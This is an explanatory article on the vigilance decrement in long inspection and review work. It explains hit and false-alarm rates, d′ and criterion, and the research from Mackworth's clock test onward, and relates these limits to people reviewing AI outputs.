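# Vigilance decrement and fatigue in long inspection and review work

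## Inspection work and how its accuracy is measured

Inspection means examining items one after another to find the few with something wrong. Factory inspectors look for flaws in machined parts, airport screeners for weapons in X-ray images of bags, radiologists for tumours in mammograms, and proofreaders for errors in a text. What an inspector looks for is called the target. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives a typical error rate of 20 to 30 per cent for inspection tasks, with a minimum of about one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject jobs. It also reports that manufacturing inspectors miss real defects much more often than they reject good parts.

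Suppose an inspector has been checking items for three hours, nearly all of them sound, and has just passed another hundred. Anyone deciding how far to trust that result would find it useful to know how many faults the inspector missed, and whether they would have missed fewer in the first half hour. The same problem now arises with text, code and decisions that AI systems produce, since laws and guidelines in many countries call for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to an automated decision process does not by itself improve the outcomes. How many hours of AI output one person can reliably check depends a good deal on why people miss things.

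### Four causes of misses

Shalev observes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that spotting a spelling mistake in a single sentence is easy, but reviewing a long text is harder. Researchers have found at least four separate causes for this difference, though people tend to put it down to tiredness.

Time on task is how long a person has worked at the same checking task since the last break. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of occasional targets as time on task increases. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s with observers who watched a clock-like pointer for rare jumps. Fatigue here means tiredness built up over a shift, a night or several days. A radiologist who comes back from a break in the ninth hour of a shift has almost no time on task but may have a great deal of fatigue. A colleague who starts fresh at eight and reads without a pause until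 ten has two hours of time on task but may have little fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, treat the two separately and suggest that fatigue towards the end of a long shift may be greater than whatever develops within one reading session.

Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of the targets. This low-prevalence effect can occur even in short sessions with rested inspectors. Satisfaction of search is a narrower effect in which an inspector finds one target and overlooks another in the same item, as when a radiologist finds one fracture in an image and misses a second. It can also occur without fatigue, even on the first item of the day.

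In real work the causes often occur together. Late in a night shift, a reader may be tired, two hours into a session, and have just read two hundred normal images in a row. Counting errors by time of day cannot show which of these caused them. The causes may also reinforce one another. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that a reader's expectation of normal cases may lower detection as a low-prevalence session continues, which would look like an effect of time on task. The distinction matters because a twenty-minute break could plausibly reverse a decline caused by time on task, but it is doubtful that it would do so for fatigue in the tenth hour of a shift, and it would not remedy the effect of rare targets.

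### Hits, false alarms and percent correct

An inspector's yes-or-no judgment has four possible outcomes. Reporting a target that is there is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target in a sound item is a false alarm, and passing a sound item is a correct rejection.

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty, so prevalence is 5 per cent. The inspector finds 40 of the faulty items and misses 10. Of the 950 sound items, the inspector wrongly flags 95 and correctly passes 855. The hit rate H is 40/50, or 0.80, and the false alarm rate F is 95/950, or 0.10. The other two rates can be calculated from these, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F.

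The percentage of correct judgments, here 89.5, is a poor summary of accuracy, because somebody who passed all 1,000 items without looking would score 95. The percentage can mislead even when there are equal numbers of targets and non-targets. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows this with two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One is right 84 per cent of the time and the other 74 per cent, yet both are equally good at telling old faces from new. The second person says "old" far more readily, and so recognises nearly every old face but also accepts half the new ones.

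### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these two aspects of performance. It assumes that every item gives the inspector some evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the amount varies because some cracks are faint and some harmless scratches look like cracks. Plotted on one scale, the evidence from sound and faulty items forms two overlapping bell curves. The inspector sets a cut-off and reports every item whose evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the faulty-item curve that lies above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the same share for the sound-item curve.

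Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point where the curves cross. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Any spreadsheet can compute it. A d′ of 0 means that the inspector cannot tell faulty items from sound ones at all. A positive c means that the inspector leans towards passing items, and a negative c that the inspector leans towards flagging them. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, Wixted's printed formula among them, and the meaning of the sign then reverses.)

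For the inspector above, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12 and c is about 0.22. This inspector is fairly good at seeing faults but slightly reluctant to report them. Neither formula includes prevalence, so if only 5 of the 1,000 items were faulty and the inspector behaved exactly as before, d′ and c would stay the same. But the inspector would raise about 100 false alarms for every 4 faults found. People generally behave differently when targets become rare, so the effect of prevalence has to be studied separately.

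Ranking inspectors by hit rate alone can put them in the wrong order. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80 per cent, but also 35 per cent of the acceptable ones. Putting those overall rates into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. The nuclear inspectors found more faults than the imaginary inspector by rejecting about a third of the good parts, and they were much worse at telling good parts from bad.

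### Two ways to the same fall in hits

Suppose the inspector finds only 35 of every 50 faulty items later in the day, so the hit rate drops from 0.80 to 0.70. A supervisor who records only the faults found can't learn anything beyond this drop.

The inspector may see faults as well as ever but now want more evidence before reporting one. In that case, d′ stays at 2.12, c rises to about 0.54, and false alarms drop from 95 to about 52, because the inspector also applies the stricter cut-off to sound items. Percent correct rises to 93.3 even though the inspector misses more faults.

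The other possibility is that faulty and sound items have become harder to tell apart. If false alarms stay at 95 while hits fall to 35, d′ falls to about 1.81. c also rises to 0.38, although the inspector demands as much evidence as before, because c is measured from the point where the curves cross, and that point shifts when the curves move closer together. The cut-off is still 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound item, but the crossing point has moved from 1.06 to 0.90. So a rise in c alone does not prove that an inspector has grown more cautious.

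An inspector may also stop paying attention for a while and let items go by unseen, which the formulas handle badly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of 75 years of research, traces this idea to work from 1963 and points out that a period without responses would be hard to tell from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. For example, if the inspector fails to look at one item in eight and judges the rest as well as before, hits fall to 35 and false alarms to about 83. The calculated sensitivity and criterion both change, even though the inspector's actual sensitivity and caution have not.

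| | At the start | Stricter criterion | Lower sensitivity | One item in eight unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, of 50 | 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Sound items flagged, of 950 | 95 | 52 | 95 | 83 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Percent correct | 89.5 | 93.3 | 89.0 | 90.2 |

The difference matters because the remedies differ. Instructions and incentives can shift a criterion, as Wixted notes. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to learn that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Differing criteria later proved to be part of the explanation, and the profession responded by instructing radiologists to go through all the images with a lenient criterion first, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

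Instructions of that kind don't restore lost sensitivity. If a supervisor tells the inspector in the "lower sensitivity" column to flag anything doubtful, hits can climb back to 40, but false alarms rise to about 159, compared with 95 at the start, because the inspector is no better at seeing faults than before the instruction.

Stanislaw and Todorov write that the fall in factory inspectors' hit rate over a shift usually comes from a change of criterion, and that remedies based on this view would fail if sensitivity had dropped instead. Researchers still disagree about whether criterion or sensitivity is responsible. Early studies of long watches mostly counted missed targets and paid little attention to false alarms. According to *The vigilance decrement*, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained the distinction at a symposium in 1961. A participant had reported that practice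 increased correct detections and reduced false ones, and supposed that Broadbent would call this a stricter criterion. Broadbent replied that a stricter criterion lowers both numbers, so practice must have increased sensitivity. Two years later, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published experiments showing that the criterion became stricter over time, while experiments by Jane Mackworth and a colleague showed a loss of sensitivity, measured as d′.

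### What the measures require

When hits fall during a long task, false alarms can help show whether people have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target or lost sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. A matching fall in false alarms suggests a stricter criterion, while level or rising false alarms suggest lost sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why this test often fails. In many laboratory vigilance tasks, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start, so the rate can barely fall and a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity.

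A false alarm rate of exactly zero is a bigger problem because z(0) is minus infinity, which makes d′ infinite. The most common correction, as Stanislaw and Todorov describe it, is to replace the zero rate with 0.5 divided by the number of sound items. d′ then depends on the size of the batch. An inspector with a hit rate of 0.80 and no false alarms gets a d′ of about 4.1 from 950 sound items and about 3.4 from 95. A reported change in sensitivity deserves some suspicion if it rests on only a handful of false alarms.

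The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, but researchers cannot confirm this from a set of yes-or-no answers. Faults may well vary more than sound items do. If the faulty curve in the worked example were one and a half times as wide as the sound one, a stricter criterion alone, lowering hits from 40 to 35, would make d′ appear to rise from 2.12 to about 2.28. Researchers can check the widths by asking inspectors to rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no, because each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion.

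Signal detection theory describes a decision about evidence that the inspector already has. Inspecting a wing or an X-ray also involves searching, and a crack the inspector never looks at provides no evidence. See, Drury and colleagues describe inspection as search followed by decision, and regard search as the part most likely to go wrong. An inspector who stops searching each item a little sooner will miss more defects, but d′ and c cannot show that the shorter search is the cause.

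Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same framework to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The wrong output is the target, and an objection to a sound output is a false alarm. Computing either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is usually difficult outside the laboratory because unnoticed misses go uncounted. In breast screening, for example, finding the misses can take years of follow-up. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and another 2,046 developed symptoms of cancer within three years. If all the later cancers are counted as misses, the programme's hit rate was about 81 per cent, though some of those tumours may not have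 been visible at screening. At that prevalence, a reader has to examine about 5,000 women to meet 50 cancers, which is still too few to measure accuracy precisely, because a drop from 40 found to 35 could easily be due to chance.

Medical papers such as this one call the hit rate "sensitivity" and the correct rejection rate "specificity". In signal detection theory, sensitivity is d′, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report separately. If a radiologist only becomes less willing to report an abnormality, the hit rate falls but d′ stays the same. Here, "sensitivity" always means d′.

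## The fall in detection during a long watch

During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev says the aim was to find the best shift length for an airborne radar operator.

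### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a much simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face like the hand of a clock, in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the double jump. Shalev gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both would be right if the 12 jumps in each half hour all fell within a 20-minute period. At 12 per half hour, a two-hour watch contained 48 double jumps among 7,200 movements, or one in 150.

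According to the summary in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection dropped by about 10 per cent after the first half hour, then declined gradually and only slightly over the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found similar curves, though at different levels. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three from a 1963 review, all from tasks with about 30 targets an hour. The share of targets missed rose from about 15 to 25 per cent in one of them, and from around 30 per cent to nearly half in the other two.

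Mackworth also varied the conditions. Some people watched for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them, and the rest restored their detection completely. Others watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came after an hour. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned this group to be on high alert at that point and to expect more double jumps, but the warning had no effect. Telling participants how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the fall in detection.

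The telephone message both interrupted participants and encouraged them to try harder, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The danger-zone result suggests that the interruption mattered more, since a warning to be especially alert had no effect by itself.

People also become slower during a watch. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins had participants press a button whenever a light flashed while they watched a clock for double jumps. Detection of the jumps fell, and responses to the flashes slowed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. On average, participants detected the most double jumps and made the fewest false reports when they were responding fastest to the light.

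### Conditions that produce the fall

In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) tried to estimate the usual size of the fall from 37 studies of simple visual targets published between 1950 and 1971. The results looked random when plotted on one graph. A pattern appeared only after Teichner sorted the studies by the share of targets that people detected at the start. The average loss was then about 10 percentage points, with half of it in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

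These figures are rough. Few of the studies had properly measured how well people could detect the targets before the watch began, so Teichner took each study's best score in the first half hour as its starting level. A best score probably includes some good luck, so later scores would tend to be lower even if nobody's attention had slipped. This may partly explain why the studies that started above 90 per cent fell the most, towards about 70, while those that started between 30 and 39 per cent showed no fall. Many studies also reported their results in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which would hide a rapid early drop and make the decline look smaller.

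An average also hides differences between people. Dobbins (1961), in *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance*, a research plan for the US Army, cites an experiment in which 20 to 50 per cent of a group did not show the group's overall decline. People's overall detection rates were quite stable. When researchers retested people within four weeks, the two scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 for visual tasks. But someone who did well at a visual task did not necessarily do well at a listening task.

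How much detection falls over a watch depends greatly on the task. Detection improves as targets last longer, up to about four seconds. In experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand, people watched for short pauses in its movement. Teichner shows that detection fell little over time among those watching for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but fell a lot among those watching for shorter ones.

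Event rate, the number of items a person must judge per minute, may matter even more. Detection is lower and tends to fall further when events come quickly, even if the share of targets stays the same. Irregular timing also makes detection worse. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes this to people losing the short rests they can take when they know the next event is two seconds away.

The effect of complexity is less clear. In a 1963 experiment, the performance of people who monitored three displays at once began to decline from the first target. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many targets throughout.

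*The vigilance decrement* recounts how Broadbent summarized some of this work in 1971. He expected people to become less able to tell targets from non-targets when events were fast, and more reluctant to report what they saw when events were slow and targets brief. He expected no fall in detection when targets stayed in view.

So the classic effect applies to people who watch without a break for brief, infrequent targets, at moments they cannot predict and at a pace they do not set. A person reviewing a contract or code, however, sets the pace, and an error stays on the page until somebody finds it. Under Broadbent's rule, detection should not fall in that case. But a reviewer who skims looks at each line only briefly, so an error may be much like a brief flash on a screen.

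### A stricter criterion or lost sensitivity

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported that the criterion becomes stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. The hit rate did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's first experiments, which left a gap in their evidence. They tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After each flash participants answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory again found no sign of a fall in sensitivity (d′).

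Mackworth and Taylor used the sweeping clock hand with its brief pauses, and their participants raised enough false alarms to measure d′. It fell as the watch went on, both in this task and in a forced-choice version, in which participants had to choose which of several intervals held the target. Caution can't lower the score in a forced-choice test because participants can't answer "nothing there". *Signal Detection and Decision Interval* (1965) describes another study with this kind of clock. Housewives in groups of seven, each in a separate booth, watched it on television monitors for pauses of a quarter of a second or less. Their d′ also fell during the run.

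Broadbent and Gregory suggested that d′ might fall only in tasks that make difficult demands on the senses. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range of difficulty.

The pace of the task was a better candidate. In 1965 Jane Mackworth had people look for brighter flashes among ordinary ones, and d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Three years later she compared the sweeping clock with the original jumping one, and d′ fell only with the sweeping clock. So in the best-known experiment in the field, which used the jumping clock, people may have become more reluctant to report a double jump without becoming less able to see one.

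By 1970 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, and a colleague had listed more than ten studies in which d′ held steady. Swets reviewed about 30 more in 1977, roughly half of them from industry. In many of these studies the criterion became stricter during the watch, and this often accounted for the whole fall in hits. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

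### Comparison with a remembered standard

Raja Parasuraman set out to explain why d′ fell in some studies and not in others. He and D. R. Davies sorted the published tasks by the sense involved, the number of sources to watch, the event rate and the kind of comparison required.

Psychologists call an inspection task simultaneous if everything the inspector needs is in view, and successive if the inspector must compare each item with a remembered standard. For example, rejecting tiles that are too dark is a simultaneous task if each tile arrives beside a sample of the correct shade, and a successive task if the tiles arrive alone.

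Parasuraman's 1979 paper, which *The vigilance decrement* describes, reported that d′ fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate. Swets counted 24 or more events a minute as a high rate. Neither the number of sources nor whether people were looking or listening mattered. Some studies that combined a successive task with a high event rate still found no fall.

Parasuraman then tested the rule directly. In the first experiment, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and targets had a tone hidden in the noise. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and targets were slightly louder. Targets came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so one sound in 15 was a target at both rates. Participants rated their confidence after every sound.

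Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and speed, which is consistent with people becoming more cautious. Sensitivity (d′) declined only when the task was successive and the sounds came quickly.

The simultaneous task didn't require memory, but it also asked people to pick a tone out of noise, and either difference might have kept d′ from falling. The second experiment therefore used two lights that flashed together. In the successive version, the target was a slight dimming of both lights, which people could notice only by remembering how bright the lights had been. In one simultaneous version, a single light dimmed, so people could compare it with the other. In another, a small circle appeared in the middle of one light. Hits fell in all three versions, but d′ again fell only in the successive one.

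Parasuraman attributed the loss to the burden on memory. Klein and Feltmate are not convinced, because the targets in a successive task also closely resemble the repeated events, and the brain may respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. This would make a slightly louder tone harder to detect but might not affect detection of a tone hidden in noise. The experiments support the rule about when d′ falls but don't establish why it falls.

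### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that reported some measure of sensitivity in adults. For each of the 138 conditions in these studies, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of random variation in the scores. A result of zero meant no change, and a positive number meant a loss.

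The mean was 0.73 and the median 0.55. A few very large values, including one near 5, pulled up the mean, but most conditions showed a loss. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity falls in a wide variety of tasks, well beyond the combination Parasuraman had identified. Swets had come close to the opposite conclusion 18 years earlier.

See and colleagues calculated the effect of 0.73 by dividing the drop by the error left over when each person is compared with themselves over time. The usual scale in psychology, on which 0.73 would count as fairly large, divides by how much people differ from each other. The leftover error is normally smaller than those differences, so dividing by it gives a bigger number for the same drop. Neither kind of figure can be converted into a number of extra missed targets.

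The analysis also added a new distinction, between sensory tasks and cognitive ones. A sensory target is a physical change, such as a brighter light. A cognitive target is defined by its meaning, as when people watch a stream of blurred digits for a zero. Event rates ran from 5 to 60 a minute, and their effect depended on both the stimulus and the kind of comparison, as *The vigilance decrement* shows:

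| Comparison | Sensory targets | Cognitive targets |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Loss shrinks modestly as events speed up | Loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |
| Successive | Loss grows from near zero to about 1.0 | Loss shrinks modestly as events speed up |

Parasuraman's experiments used sensory targets, and for those the old rule still holds, with the biggest losses in fast successive tasks. For letters, digits and words, the pattern reverses. The reversal has no obvious simple explanation, and a three-way interaction drawn from studies that differ in many other ways should be treated with some caution.

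### Too few false alarms

In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek challenged the idea of a sensitivity loss. They argued that most modern vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for researchers to distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity, so many of the reported losses of sensitivity may not have happened.

In a made-up example, a watcher judges 500 non-targets in each half of a session and has a true d′ of 4.5 throughout. In the first half, the watcher detects 94.5 per cent of targets and raises one false alarm, which gives the correct d′. The watcher then becomes more cautious, and the cut-off moves up by 0.7 standard deviations. Hits fall to about 82 per cent, and the expected number of false alarms falls to less than 0.1, so the actual count will almost always be zero. With the usual correction for a zero, the calculated d′ is about 4.0, half a point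 lower than before, even though the watcher's eyesight and attention haven't changed.

Thomson and colleagues supported this with an experiment. People watched a series of words and responded whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for an animal. For the second group, lures replaced some of the object words. The lures named creatures without four legs, appeared as often as the targets, and were similar enough to them to cause false alarms.

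When the researchers calculated sensitivity (d′) from all the words together, it fell in both groups. When they used only the targets and the lures, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell. They concluded that the general belief that sensitivity declines had little empirical basis.

Data from another laboratory support this. In 2021, Luna and colleagues tested many people on a task in which they judged the direction of arrows and also had to notice when the central arrow was slightly out of line. Sensitivity appeared to fall, but *The vigilance decrement* reports that this happened only in people who raised almost no false alarms, and not in those who started with a relatively high false alarm rate.

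In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied that Thomson and colleagues had misread earlier research, misapplied it to their own study and left out key parts of the literature. They also objected that the word task was not a traditional vigilance task. Klein and Feltmate agree that the 2016 paper ignores large parts of the field.

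The omissions matter because some of the older studies don't have this problem. Mackworth and Taylor had plenty of false alarms in most conditions, and their forced-choice test did not depend on a criterion. Parasuraman's first experiment used confidence ratings, which provide several criteria to measure from. A shortage of false alarms can't easily explain those results, but it could explain the results in many of the conditions in the 1995 meta-analysis. Finding out how many would require going back to the original data.

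Hancock and Szalma, who had co-written the reply, later ran the word task themselves. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), they tested 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the 2016 results when they used corrected measures and measures that do not assume bell curves. This answers any worry that the original result was a fluke of online testing, but it does not show whether the task is a fair model of a long watch.

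In 1970 Swets and his colleague advised researchers to use weaker targets and to aim for false alarm rates above 2 per cent, so that d′ would be reliable. Harry Jerison, who had run vigilance experiments since the 1950s, thought that because people on watch rarely raise false alarms, a task altered to produce them might no longer be the task that Mackworth studied. Teichner left signal detection measures out of the 1972 analysis altogether, partly because false alarms were so scarce.

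### Lapses of attention

Both sides in this dispute assumed that the watcher was at least looking, although Jerison and R. M. Pickett had proposed in 1963 that attention sometimes lapses altogether.

In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found a way to separate lapses from the other two causes. They varied the signal from very weak to very strong and plotted how often people reported a target at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. If people become more cautious, the curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they become less sensitive, it gets flatter, because their answers to strong and weak signals become more similar. If they have lapses, the top of the curve drops, because someone who is not paying attention will miss even an obvious target.

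McCarley and Yamani compared the curves from early and late in a watch and found good evidence of all three changes. This seemed to confirm the sensitivity loss with a method that does not rely on counting rare false alarms. But *The vigilance decrement* reports that when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to Luna's arrow data in 2022, they found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

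*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger experiment that gave stronger evidence against a loss of sensitivity. In it, 356 people judged whether two small marks on a screen were further apart than a set distance. The researchers showed the marks in moving visual noise 40 times a minute to make a loss of sensitivity likely. The task also seems to meet both of Parasuraman's requirements, since the pace was fast and people had to remember the set distance. The researchers found decisive evidence that people became more cautious, lapsed more often and made fewer lucky guesses, but that their sensitivity did not fall. They then reanalysed data from an earlier study that had reported a loss, and traced that loss to a flaw in the statistical model.

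*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* describes two similar online experiments, with 102 and 192 participants, in which caution, lapses and guessing also changed. These experiments compared the first four minutes of the task with the last four, which is very different from studying a two-hour watch over the Bay of Biscay. Shalev considers it an open question whether a decline over minutes and a decline over an hour are the same phenomenon.

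Telling inspectors to report faults more readily would not help with lapses, because an inspector who is not paying attention can miss even an obvious fault.

Klein and Feltmate conclude in *The vigilance decrement* that a measured loss of sensitivity can certainly be an artefact of too few false alarms, or of lapses and guesses, but that it would be wrong to rule out a real loss in every kind of watch. They want researchers to repeat the sorting of tasks by Parasuraman and See, using methods that can't create a false decline. Until someone does, the stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the explanation. The evidence for lapses is newer but fairly consistent, and a true loss of sensitivity remains possible in some fast and demanding tasks.

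## Explanations of the fall in detection

During a long watch, people become more reluctant to report what they see, and their attention lapses more often. Researchers can measure both changes without knowing their causes. Psychologists have proposed explanations since the 1940s, and they still disagree about whether detection falls because watching for rare targets is too hard or because it is too easy.

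### A resource that runs out

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that this kind of watching takes a lot of effort. Psychologists had long assumed that it took little, and that people did it badly because they were understimulated. On Warm and colleagues' theory, each judgment uses up some of a limited attentional resource, and detection falls because a steady stream of items uses the resource faster than it can recover. Helton and Russell (2015) identify the resource with specific executive processes, which direct attention and control what a person does with information. They object to critics who confuse it with willpower in general.

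Depletion theory predicts that detection will fall faster in demanding tasks and that rest is the way to restore it. Its supporters also use it to explain a loss of sensitivity (d′). The 2016 claim that sensitivity may not fall at all therefore also challenged the theory, and Fraulini and colleagues defended it in their reply.

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, in which people rate the mental workload of a watch as high and report feeling less engaged and more distressed than before it. These changes in mood are larger when the task is harder. Grier and colleagues (2003) took such results to mean that detection fails because resources decline, not because arousal is low. The ratings show that watching isn't restful, but they are weaker evidence that resources run out, because a dull task can also feel like hard work to someone who would rather be doing something else.

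Experiments on working memory, the short-term store for information in use, test the theory more specifically. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when the task required spatial memory than when it required another kind. In other experiments, performance fell significantly when people had to use spatial and verbal memory together. These results would be expected if remembering and watching draw on the same mental resources. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have found that loading working memory makes no difference to the fall.

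A recent experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch grey characters that flashed for 40 milliseconds, about one a second. The students pressed a key for a zero and ignored Ds and backward Ds. The task took nine minutes, with ten-second pauses between its five blocks. During the pauses, about half the students saw their accuracy score for the block they had just finished, while the rest saw only a countdown.

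Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block in the group without scores, or about 0.7 from the first block to the last. In the group with scores, it fell by 0.03 per block, or about 0.1 in all. If a resource was running out, both groups should have declined at about the same rate, even if the scores made people try harder and perform better throughout. Everyone had the same pauses, so extra rest can't explain the difference.

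Nine minutes is short, though, and targets were common, at one character in six. Robison and colleagues cite other studies in which feedback improved performance without slowing the decline, and a few in which it didn't help at all. In some experiments, random scores given as feedback have helped, which suggests that feedback works at least partly by motivating people.

Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that neurons gradually use up the glucose available to them, but that the brain can draw on stored glycogen for short bursts of extra effort. If it draws on this store only when the task seems worth it, a score or a reward could stop the decline even though glucose is running low, so a version of the depletion account might still hold. There is little direct evidence for this proposal yet, and it would make depletion harder to refute, since a supporter could attribute any sudden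 recovery to the reserve. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), a conference paper, calls depletion the most popular account of the decrement but describes it as qualitative and vague.

### Boredom and mindlessness

In 1997 Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed nearly the reverse, that a monotonous task demands so little that people withdraw their attention from it and carry on mechanically. To study this, they reversed the usual task. People saw a stream of digits and pressed a key for every one except, for example, the 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so someone who presses at a 3 has probably stopped paying attention. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people with brain injuries made more of these errors than healthy people, and that healthy people who made more of them also had more slips of attention in everyday life.

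On this theory, detection should fall more on a duller task, and extra demands should reduce the fall. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some experiments that support this. In one, people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do. In several others, a more engaging or varied task improved performance.

The workload ratings count against the mindlessness model, as does the evidence that detection often falls faster when targets are harder to tell from non-targets. Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2005), in *Signal Regularity and the Mindlessness Model of Vigilance*, tested the model by varying how regularly the targets came. People picked up subtle patterns in the timing, and this affected their performance. That is hard to reconcile with a mindless observer. The digit task may also not be a good test of vigilance. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study in which researchers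 linked errors on the task to an excessive readiness to press and judged the digits too easy to tell apart.

Both theories may be right, but about different tasks. In an experiment, Hemmerich's co-authors found that detection fell markedly when the mental load was low or high, but not when it was moderate. That would explain why some researchers find that added demand helps detection and others find that it harms it. Researchers who looked for the pattern again have not always found it.

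### Mind wandering

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, suggest that the total amount of attention stays the same while its use changes. They assume that the mind wanders by default and that people need executive control to keep it on a task. As control weakens over time, more attention goes to the person's own thoughts.

Mind wandering can explain why performance falls more on demanding tasks, even if no mental resource is depleted. Seli and colleagues (2018) point out that an easy task needs only a small share of a person's attention, so people can daydream through much of it with little effect on their performance. A difficult task leaves very little attention to spare. People report more mind wandering during easy tasks. In the two experiments in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (2026),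 people reported the least mind wandering during a demanding simulation with several tasks at once, although making each task harder had no significant effect.

The theory also predicts that mind wandering increases as performance falls. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute version of the digit task and interrupted them 15 times to ask where their attention had been. Accuracy fell by about 7 per cent between the first third of the task and the last. Over the same period, mind wandering rose from 1.44 to 1.82 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48).

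A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in the decline unexplained, and it can't show whether the rise in mind wandering caused the decline or the reverse. Mind wandering rose less among students who said they were motivated or interested, and their response times stayed steadier. If mind wandering were the main cause of the errors, their accuracy should also have fallen less, but the difference was not significant.

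It is also unclear why control should weaken. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found no weakening over time, and another in which people's loss of control was only slightly related to their fall in detection. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2013, the opportunity-cost theory. It holds that people unconsciously compare the value of continuing a task with the value of whatever else they could be doing, and give the task less attention as its relative value falls.

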